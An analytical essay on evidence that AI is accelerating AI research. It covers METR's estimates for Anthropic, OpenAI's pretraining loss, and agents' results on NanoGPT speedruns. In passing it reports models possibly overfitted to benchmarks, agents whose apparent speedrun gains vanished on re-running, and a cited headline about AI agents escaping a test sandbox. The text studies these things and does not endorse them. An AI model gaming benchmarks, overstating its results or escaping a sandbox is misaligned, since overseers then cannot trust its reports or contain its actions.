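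The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models belong in the fit or how the scale should work. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. That assumption has a large effect because recent models are at the top of the scale. If a different assumption shrank the points there by a quarter and left those for older models unchanged, 1.9 would become about 1.4. Lewis's objection that no capability scale has units of equal size therefore matters for this estimate.

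METR also got 1.4 when it added models from other developers, and it offered two explanations for why this was lower than the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the rise that followed and mean that 1.4 is closer to the truth. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would distort the combined trend and mean that 1.9 is closer. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR raised similar concerns about its own estimate, namely that Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025 and that its recent models may be overfitted to the benchmarks.

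### One jump or a faster trend?

Critics of the estimate point to Mythos, a family of models that Anthropic introduced above its Opus family. If Mythos raised scores once and progress then continued at the old rate, a straight line fitted to the later models' scores would still be steeper than the earlier trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this was a valid reading of the public models alone.

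METR answers that newer, unreleased models kept the scores rising at the faster rate. Those models lengthen the data series, and its length matters a great deal. The table shows three invented cases in which scores rose by 15 points a year before some date, and how many points they would gain afterwards.

| Months later | Trend twice as steep | Jump of 7.5 points, old trend | Jump of 4 points, trend 1.65 times as steep |
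|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 11.3 | 10.2 |
| 6 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 16.4 |
| 9 | 22.5 | 18.8 | 22.6 |
| 12 | 30.0 | 22.5 | 28.8 |

After six months, a doubled trend and a single jump give the same score. After a year they are 7.5 points apart, and if scores are still on the steeper line, a single jump is hard to defend as the explanation. Mowshowitz reports that the newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, a figure in one of Anthropic's earlier model reports, to about 1.9. A single jump should have lowered the estimate, because it adds less to the average rate as time passes.

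The combination in the last column is much harder to rule out. After a year, it differs from the doubled trend by little more than a point, while the confidence range for a single model on Epoch AI's public index can span about seven points. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) argues for an explanation of this kind. dprkay, a pseudonymous forum writer, had an AI model redraw METR's graph with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one matched the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the first Mythos model, to give researchers time to benefit from it, raised the ratio to 1.69.

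dprkay also notices that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and score within two points of them. They may be different versions of the same pretrained models. If so, METR's answer rests on fewer independent data points than the graph suggests.

But the acceleration remains when the Mythos models are left out. Without them, dprkay finds that recent scores rise by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The smaller models could not continue at that rate for long without overtaking the larger ones. They may have been catching up through distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In that case, some of the recent speed comes from spreading the Mythos gain to other models and will end once they catch up.

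dprkay's own conclusion is that METR is right about the present rate, but that the rate was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. The objection therefore reduces the estimate for most of the year without eliminating the acceleration. It also leaves open whether the rate is still rising, since a series of lines that each get steeper would look like the compounding case.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

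An index of test scores can show that progress sped up, but not why. METR therefore weighed AI assistance against other possible causes, and it is most confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute.

Steady growth in compute adds about the same number of points each year, so compute could explain a change in the trend only if its growth sped up. Suppose, for illustration, that training compute quadrupled every year before the break and provided half of a 15-point annual gain. If everything else still provided 7.5 points, compute would have to provide 21.5 to raise the total to 29. If points rise with the logarithm of compute, it would then have to grow more than fiftyfold a year. A change that large would be obvious in Anthropic's records, and METR had access to the company's figures for training compute.

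This finding covers only the growth of training compute over the whole period, and dprkay suggests it may not rule out a single large increase for Mythos. It doesn't cover compute for experiments or the number of researchers. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers whom METR quotes credited staff growth, and one of them thought it mattered most.

METR's interviews show how AI could be raising the pace. One researcher said that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, and that with AI assistance they now test far more ideas. Brinsa reports informal polls in which staff credited AI with making them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. However, AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, where researchers described only "signs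 of life".

Based on this and on evidence it could not publish, METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It called this guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. METR also thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. The order of events supports this, because only earlier models could have helped to produce Mythos's first high score. dprkay expects a delay before a new model's help shows up in its successors, perhaps three to six months for improvements to pretraining.

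If progress is 2 times as fast as before, the increase is 1.0 times the old rate. When AI provides 80% of that increase, progress without AI would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies the pace by

2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

This matches the figure that *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives from METR's estimates. If AI's share were only 50%, the same calculation would give 1.3. With a share of 80%, it would give 1.2 for a total acceleration of 1.3, and 2.1 for a total acceleration of 3. Uncertainty about the total acceleration matters at least as much as uncertainty about AI's share.

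### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could publish its main conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and tell readers whether a finding depended on that material. Bot Mutiny reports that METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These would be especially useful for judging how much AI contributes to progress, because they concern the steps between faster research and better models.

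Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR reported this reason without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the public evidence does. That may be true of the overall speed of progress, but not all of the hidden evidence indicates that AI is the cause. METR says that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations". One Anthropic researcher favoured a factor other than AI as the explanation, but the name of that factor is redacted.

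The missing analysis of bottlenecks also affects forecasts. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. The previous section's disagreement about computing for experiments depends on whether such a bottleneck exists, but outsiders can't examine how METR reached its conclusion.

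### The acceleration of 2024

AI progress sped up in 2024, before AI agents were doing much research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

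Two scores on the index illustrate their effect. GPT-4.5, the product of OpenAI's huge and troublesome pretraining run, scored about 137 in February 2025. The small reasoning model o3-mini, released a month earlier, scored 141. Their confidence ranges overlap, but GPT-4.5's much larger pretraining run did not give it a lead.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the pattern more carefully. It fits eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. The curves include a straight line, a line with one break, an exponential curve and a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The paper fits each curve to the earlier data and scores it on how well it predicts the later data, mainly over the next six months.

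Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the public index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. The best overall fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. dprkay sees the same combination at Mythos, so a jump and a steeper trend can easily occur together.

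The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Developers have not targeted this setting with reinforcement learning. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to show a change in the trend.

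METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so the recent acceleration comes on top of this earlier one. The earlier episode also shows that a new training method can nearly double the rate of progress without much help from AI in the research. However, Epoch AI could not isolate a single cause, because developers were using more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer at the same time.

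In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson separates the self-improvement loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must think at least one link is stronger than they previously believed. People who doubt that AI provided much extra labour should conclude that research effort now produces more progress, as it did when reinforcement learning began to work well.

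Davidson also argues that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour rules out the strictest claims about computing bottlenecks. His argument depends on AI having caused most of the speed-up, and the public can't check that part of METR's assessment. A bottleneck could also appear later, which he considers the more plausible version of the objection.

None of this evidence measures the effect of training stability. The indexes score finished models, so a gain from a steadier training run looks the same as a gain from better data. METR also published no acceleration figures for individual stages of training. If METR's guess of 80% is right, all non-AI causes together raise the pace to only 1.2 times the old rate, including any stability fixes made without AI. Fixes that AI helped find could count toward AI's share instead. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, which is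 more direct evidence about training, but it comes from a different company.

### When Anthropic's threshold was met

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, so the difference between "almost twice" and "twice" matters in practice. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version's two conditions for meeting the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from faster growth in computing or other inputs.

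These conditions don't require AI alone to double the pace of progress. METR's central estimates imply that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.7, but overall progress is about twice as fast and AI is a plausible main cause. However, the comparison is with the fastest sustained rate, which is stricter because that rate may be higher than Anthropic's average between March 2024 and October 2025, especially if part of that period was unusually slow.

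Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. A private version, which METR also read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Brinsa reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

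In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold concerns the speed of progress, and a company can cross it before its models become dangerous.

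METR had found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence before. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and accepted that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the report. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating it completely.

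In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, the company amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

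The policy allows this, since either an observed or an expected doubling is enough. Outsiders can compare an observed rate with METR's published estimates, but a forecast depends on what Anthropic knows about models it has not released. METR saw forecasts for one such model, and Anthropic redacted the details.

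## Did repaired pretraining cause the jump of 2026?

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely improved for almost three years and then fell rapidly in 2026. Its chief executive admits that the company had fallen behind on pretraining, so its record is the closest thing to a natural experiment on the effect of repairing pretraining. But OpenAI also gained chips, methods and AI assistance over the same period, and there is no control group to separate their effects from those of a repair. A repair probably explains how the jump began, but it is less clear why the loss kept falling afterwards. Two broad capability indexes show no matching jump.

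### Thirteen base models

OpenAI tested 13 base models, which have finished pretraining but had no later training, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. The models date from GPT-3.5 onwards. Cotra and Denain plotted the loss by release date and fitted two joined straight lines, leaving an unreleased internal model out of the fit. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

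A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability on the correct token by about 2% in relative terms, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by 17%.

The early part of the jump was partly a recovery. GPT-4.5 had reached a loss of about 0.876 in February 2025, but OpenAI's next models went back to roughly GPT-4's level. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, but Don't Worry About the Vase puts GPT-5.5 only about level with GPT-4.5. OpenAI therefore needed at least a year to match its earlier result, though it may have done so with a cheaper model, and it surpassed that result only after GPT-5.5.

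The slow period also makes the fast one look more dramatic. The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and the later model that scored about 0.76. If that model dates from the autumn of 2026, the average fall was about 0.04 a year, twice the slow rate and about a quarter of the fast one.

Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token carries more information, so a model that predicts the code equally well has a loss about 5% higher, or 0.95 instead of 0.90. Without a correction, this change would hide progress before 2026 and exaggerate the break.

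The philosopher Toby Ord raises two other doubts. He suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. He also points out that newer models train on more code, which would help them on this particular test. Ivanov checked the second point on 19 open-weight reasoning models, using code, web text and miscellaneous data, all newer than the models' training data. The choice of text made little difference to the relation between loss and capability. This makes Ord's explanation about code less likely but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI's models were not among the 19.

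### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

Researchers usually describe the effect of computation on loss with a formula like this:

loss = E + A / C^α

C is effective compute, and E is the loss that would remain however large C became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α are constants that researchers fit to training runs. Suppose that E is 0.5, the current loss is 0.9 and α is 0.05. If effective compute grows tenfold every year, the part of the loss above E shrinks by about 11% a year. The loss then falls by 0.043 in the first year, 0.039 in the second and 0.035 in the third. Steady growth in effective compute therefore brings ever smaller improvements, whereas OpenAI's improvements became larger.

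The formula also shows how much faster effective compute would have had to grow. The yearly fall in the loss is approximately

α × (loss − E) × yearly growth in the logarithm of C

If α and E stay the same, log C must grow at least 7.1 times as fast for the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast. The table shows the required growth for different starting rates.

| Yearly growth in effective compute before the break | Yearly growth needed after it |
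|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 18-fold |
| 2-fold | 137-fold |
| 6-fold | 335,000-fold |

No laboratory could have made the jump in the last row, because even with the lowest ratio, 4, sixfold growth would have had to become 1,300-fold. If the formula holds, OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining must therefore have been growing unusually slowly before 2026. This supports the idea of a stall, but doesn't show what caused or ended it. Changes in the training text that help mainly with code could also lower the loss by more than the formula allows.

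### A backlog released at once

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) proposes an explanation for the jump that requires no contribution from AI. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods and its supply of chips kept growing. Once it solved the pretraining problem, it could use the accumulated methods and the added chips together. gw calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and faults METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

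The dates fit this explanation reasonably well. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and gw dates Spud to about March 2026, close to the break in METR's plot. gw guesses from the labels on OpenAI's chart that five to six months separated Spud from the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI would have had time for another full-size run, or for several overlapping runs of increasing size.

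Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe the same mechanism in a scenario where AI companies agree not to push pretraining loss below a limit. The companies would still have a reason to look for better methods, and a company that later dropped the limit could catch up quickly, perhaps almost to the original trend. A problem that blocks large pretraining runs would work like such a limit.

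A rough calculation shows that a backlog could be large enough. Suppose that each year, better methods normally make pretraining 2.5 times as efficient and new chips allow runs three times as large. Effective compute would then grow 7.5-fold a year, or 56-fold in two years. If the laboratory managed only twofold growth a year over that period, it would have a 14-fold backlog (56 / 4). Clearing the whole backlog in the next year, on top of that year's normal growth, would raise effective compute 105-fold, which is not far below the 137-fold in the table.

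Methods that work better at larger scale would add to the effect. Suppose a method multiplies effective compute by 1.5 in the runs a laboratory can manage now and by 3 in runs ten times as large. When the laboratory scales up tenfold, its effective compute rises twentyfold. Davidson notes that such methods can even hurt at small scale, so a laboratory limited to small runs might not know how much they would help in larger ones.

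### Did OpenAI's pretraining fail?

The strongest evidence comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told Time that "specifically on pretraining in research, we fell behind where we wanted to be", as quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026). He said this on the record and against his company's interest. But OpenAI could have fallen behind for many reasons, and he did not mention unstable runs.

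Brockman's remark about Spud is also first-hand, but he was promoting a forthcoming product, and new products tend to include results from a long period of research. The remark supports the claim that many improvements arrived together, but it doesn't establish that a fault in pretraining had held them back.

Press reports from late 2025 come closer to describing a fault, though they rely on unnamed sources. The Information's *OpenAI Pivots to Counter Gemini 3* says Google had gained in a part of model development where OpenAI had struggled for 12 months. The Decoder identifies that part as pretraining and, summarising The Information, says OpenAI's optimisations stopped working when it scaled up the model during GPT-5's development. A model codenamed Shallotpeat was meant to fix bugs in pretraining. Google's success at the same time suggests that the obstacle was specific to OpenAI and not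 a general limit of pretraining.

The reports also describe a repair under way before the loss began to fall. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google* says that Garlic, another model in development, included the fixes made for Shallotpeat. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Developing ‘Garlic’ Model to Counter Google’s Recent Gains* cites one person who knew of remarks by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, telling colleagues that Garlic did well against Google's and Anthropic's best models in coding and reasoning. These stories share an outlet and perhaps some sources, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports would be.

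gw's claim of a failure lasting two full years relies on SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, and gw treats it as common knowledge. This is the weakest link. SemiAnalysis is an outside observer, and OpenAI did complete one very large pretraining run in that period. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, more than a year's progress on the slow trend. It was troublesome and expensive, but it was a successful attempt to lower the loss.

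"Failed" may therefore mean that the results were disappointing. Optimisations that stop working at larger scale can waste a year of research without causing any loss spikes. The bugs could have been hidden numerical errors, like the faulty summation that the GPT-4.5 team found, in which case they would count as a stability problem. But none of these reports mentions spikes, divergence or rollbacks. OpenAI's record is better evidence for the value of fixing pretraining in general than of preventing unstable runs.

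Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers another explanation, which doesn't involve a failure. It argues that OpenAI chose to put its effort into later training because that brought larger gains. Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. New reasoning methods then let them match an existing model with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to train further could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of further training.

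That imbalance could not last, because if spending on later training grows tenfold every four months, it rises from a hundredth of the pretraining budget to all of it in eight months. Further growth then requires a much larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore expected training runs to grow again, possibly very quickly, because companies had kept adding chips in the meantime. It published this forecast in September 2025, several months before the break, which counts in the forecast's favour. The forecast is also compatible with gw's account, as OpenAI could have had both a technical problem and a good reason to postpone solving it.

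### What each account predicts

The accounts differ most in their predictions for models and laboratories outside the data METR fitted.

| Account | Later OpenAI models | Other laboratories | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog released after a repair | The loss falls more slowly once the backlog is gone | No matching break where pretraining never stalled | Rises sharply, then at its usual rate |
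| Return to pretraining by choice | The loss falls more slowly once runs are back on trend | A similar break where reasoning models had taken priority | Returns to its earlier trend |
| AI speeds up the research | The loss keeps falling fast, or faster | A break soon after AI becomes useful in research | Needs no unusual rise |
| Measurement artefact | The jump shrinks on other kinds of text | No common pattern | No clear link to the loss |

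The data are too recent to test the first column. The scores after the break cover less than a year, and a two-year backlog could take that long to use up. Don't Worry About the Vase describes another clear gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model, so the loss had not stopped falling by November. One more model isn't enough to distinguish a large backlog from a higher rate of discovery.

The best comparison from another laboratory is the loss curve Kaplan published for Anthropic on 4 December. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their levels. According to Techkoll, METR's view is that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR thinks this is partly because OpenAI's curve was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

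Anthropic's earlier curve was steadier, as the backlog account predicts for a company whose pretraining never stalled. But a backlog at OpenAI can't explain why Anthropic's loss also fell faster, if it did. A shared cause, such as AI assistance or a general return to larger pretraining runs, may have sped up both companies. The most likely explanation for the two curves is that both companies sped up modestly and OpenAI also recovered.

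Capability scores show a similar pattern of companies catching up at different times. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist breaks down Epoch Capabilities Index scores by company. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speedup came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had adopted earlier. If so, in 2026 each company was gaining from the stage of training where it had been behind.

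OpenAI has not published each model's training compute alongside its loss, so it is unclear how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs. gw's "compute overhang" could exist even if every chip was in use, as long as training runs had not grown along with the supply of chips. OpenAI certainly had other uses for its chips. When it finished pretraining Spud, it decided to close its video app Sora to free capacity for Spud and other priorities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally*.

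Anthropic's Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and that better algorithms have contributed more than computation in recent years. Anthropic's progress therefore didn't depend on an enormous new run. Kaplan also says that public estimates of the company's training compute have usually been too high. Outside guesses about the size of OpenAI's runs could be just as wrong, and gw's claim about unused capacity relies on such guesses.

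### Why the capability indexes show no jump

If OpenAI's models became so much better at predicting text, one would expect their capability scores to jump too. Techkoll reports that METR found no matching break in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index, the MCI. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses the MCI in its evaluations of public models.

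The two kinds of score were only loosely connected in earlier models. The figures below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's essay. The capability scores are on Anthropic's AECI scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, which happens after OpenAI measures the loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

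Loss still matters when the later training is similar. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 belongs to OpenAI's line of reasoning models, and GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points higher. At that ratio, the slow trend, in which loss falls by 0.022 a year, would add about 8 points a year, and the fast trend of 0.156 would add about 56. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole frontier, which Ivanov quotes, is 16.6 points a year. The ratio comes from only two models and may not hold for better ones, but a gain anywhere near 56 points would be hard to miss.

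METR researchers offered a possible explanation in a note of 5 December, summarised by Techkoll, which they describe as less thoroughly reviewed than their reports. A model's benchmark score depends on the quality of its base model and on how well it uses additional output tokens, for example to work through a problem before answering. OpenAI may have improved mainly its models' use of additional tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mainly its base models in 2026. Both indexes let models use as many output tokens as they need, so total scores could rise steadily while the source of the improvement changed.

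This explanation fits the table, where o1 and o3 gained points without a lower loss. But it requires gains from later training to have slowed in 2026, at about the time pretraining recovered, or the total would have risen above the trend. That could have happened if OpenAI moved chips and researchers from later training to pretraining, or if the easiest gains from reinforcement learning were gone, but nobody has shown that either happened.

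The indexes may also understate real changes. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the relevant capabilities are getting harder to measure, and a scale compressed at the top would make a real jump look smaller. A frontier trend can also miss a change at one company, because it tracks only the best model at any given time. If OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic for part of 2026, much of its recovery would have happened below the frontier.

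Ivanov's estimate that about half of open-weight progress happens at a fixed loss is consistent with this. Capability rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss (plausibly 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. Even a large improvement in loss therefore need not produce an equally large change in the overall rate of progress.

### If AI helped to make the repair

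The jump could be due to both a repair and AI assistance, because AI may have helped OpenAI find the fault. If its engineers alone would have fixed pretraining in September 2026, and AI tools brought the fix forward to February, then AI contributed a head start of seven months. Without AI, the backlog would have been slightly larger by September, and the loss would have fallen at least as steeply. That head start couldn't be inferred from the steepness of the curve after the break, which mainly reflects the size of the backlog.

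The dates suggest that people did most of the early work on the repair. Altman told staff about Shallotpeat in October 2025, and the loss began to fall faster with models released from February 2026. Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked, so the repair came before agents were heavily used. Agents may still have contributed, because coding assistants were already helping in 2025 and hours are a poor measure of how useful a suggestion is.

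AI could have contributed more to the later models. Agents were used much more heavily by August, and gw estimates that the pretraining behind GPT-6.2 took place at about that time, five to six months after Spud. Spud may also have improved the agents. If so, the repair would have fed into the self-improvement loop, because a better base model would have helped lower the loss of its successors. But dprkay expects a delay before AI's help shows up in pretraining, so only the last models in OpenAI's record could reflect much of this effect.

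OpenAI's expectations suggest that AI has played a limited role so far. Lorica reports that the company's chief scientist, Pachocki, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Since he places that burst in the future, he presumably doesn't think it caused the fall of 2026.

OpenAI could answer much of this question with records it presumably has. It could train a model with GPT-5.2's methods and GPT-6.2's computation, or extrapolate the result from smaller runs. The improvement over GPT-5.2 would measure the effect of the larger run, and the remaining gap to GPT-6.2 would measure the effect of better methods. OpenAI could then check when each method was found and how much agents had contributed. Methods from 2024 and 2025 that it had been unable to use at full size would count as backlog. If agents helped find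 other methods in 2026, that would be evidence that the loop had become faster.

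## Can AI systems find and fix training problems themselves?

AI agents can already find and fix faults in small training runs, and they have caught at least one bug that people had missed for months. There is much less evidence that they can fix an instability that appears only in a very large run. Whether AI can find such fixes itself matters because each one can help train the model that finds the next, while a fix found by people is usually a one-off gain.

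Even then, the benefit may have a limit. Suppose a laboratory takes six months to produce each model and spends one of them diagnosing training faults. If AI halves the diagnosis time, the cycle takes 5.5 months and the laboratory completes 9% more cycles. If the next model halves it again, the cycle takes 5.25 months and the total gain is 14%. This is feedback, but the cycle can't fall below five months, so the gain can't exceed 20%. It could grow further only if AI's fixes also made larger models or better designs trainable.

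### Two faults that agents diagnosed

The clearest examples come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. The fastest entries take under two minutes on eight chips. An agent called Station found that the compiled code was silently ignoring a setting that controls how far back the model's attention reaches. According to METR (2026), people had missed this bug for months. It resembles the faults that damage large training runs and whose cause doesn't show in the loss curve.

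In the second example, an agent diagnosed why an optimiser was failing. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, describes how Moonshot's Kimi K3 tried an optimiser called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, when its usual optimiser reached about 3.31. The agent built a tiny artificial problem with a known answer and reproduced the failure there. After 400 steps, SOAP still had 79% of the original error, while plain gradient descent had less than 1%. Kimi K3 then found that SOAP's steps were almost at right angles to the gradient, so they hardly reduced the error.

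SOAP regularly changes the coordinates in which it stores its running averages. The agent's code converted the average of squared gradients to the new coordinates in the same way as the average of ordinary gradients, which doesn't work for squares. When the agent rebuilt that average from scratch after each change, the steps pointed much closer to the gradient's direction and the loss in the real run fell to 3.57. That was still worse than the usual optimiser, so the agent gave up on SOAP. The agent had written the faulty code itself, and the run took little compute to repeat, but a human engineer would have debugged the problem in much the same way.

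### What the speedruns measure

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive NanoGPT records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR classified them all and found four credited to AI agents, each with a human partner. None of the four contained a deep new idea, but neither did most of the recent human records. The list of records leaves out failed attempts, so we can't tell from it how often the agents succeed or how much people steered them.

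In July, METR (2026) ran its own test, which counted the cost of labour, tokens and computing. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave six agents the March 2026 code and estimated the budget at which a person would have achieved as much as each agent. This ranged from nothing to $3,000, depending on the model. At the human rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of 1.2%. Spending more than $10,000 on agents made little difference, because they ran out of improvements they could find.

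Part of the AI agents' apparent progress was luck. Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will seem to improve even if no version is better. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but all of it disappeared when METR re-ran their final code. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real gains, although METR thought the competition's maintainer would accept only about 70% of their changes.

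Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, ran a larger test on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. It let 18 models work alone for up to eight days or so, without internet access, and required each claimed record to hold up on average over eight training runs. These are some of the best results:

| Entry | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
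|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 3,290 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Human record | 2,600 | 100% |

Two attempts by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the order of Kimi K3 and Opus 5 is weak evidence of which is better. Fable 5's lead is much larger, and Fable 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal budgets.

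The models proposed similar ideas but differed in how carefully they tested them. Weaker ones rejected an idea after a single run, or blamed it for a crash that their own bug had caused. Stronger ones repeated experiments with borderline results, retested rejected ideas when the rest of the recipe had changed, and removed components that no longer helped. Engineers need the same skills to fix unstable training, because a run can avoid a spike by chance and make a useless change appear to work.

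No model invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) suggests how much agents had relied on published human work. In that test, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could read other people's entries, and over about 10,000 runs both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, with Opus reaching 2,930 and GPT-5.5 reaching 2,950. When the rules required every idea to be new, neither improved on the baseline. In the August test, GPT-5.5 had no internet access and much less time, and it needed 3,234 steps.

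Another test, NanoGPT-Bench, gave a less favourable result. According to Prime Intellect, agents given 2.7 days and no internet access recovered less than 10% of the progress humans had made in five months.

### Real gains and gamed scores

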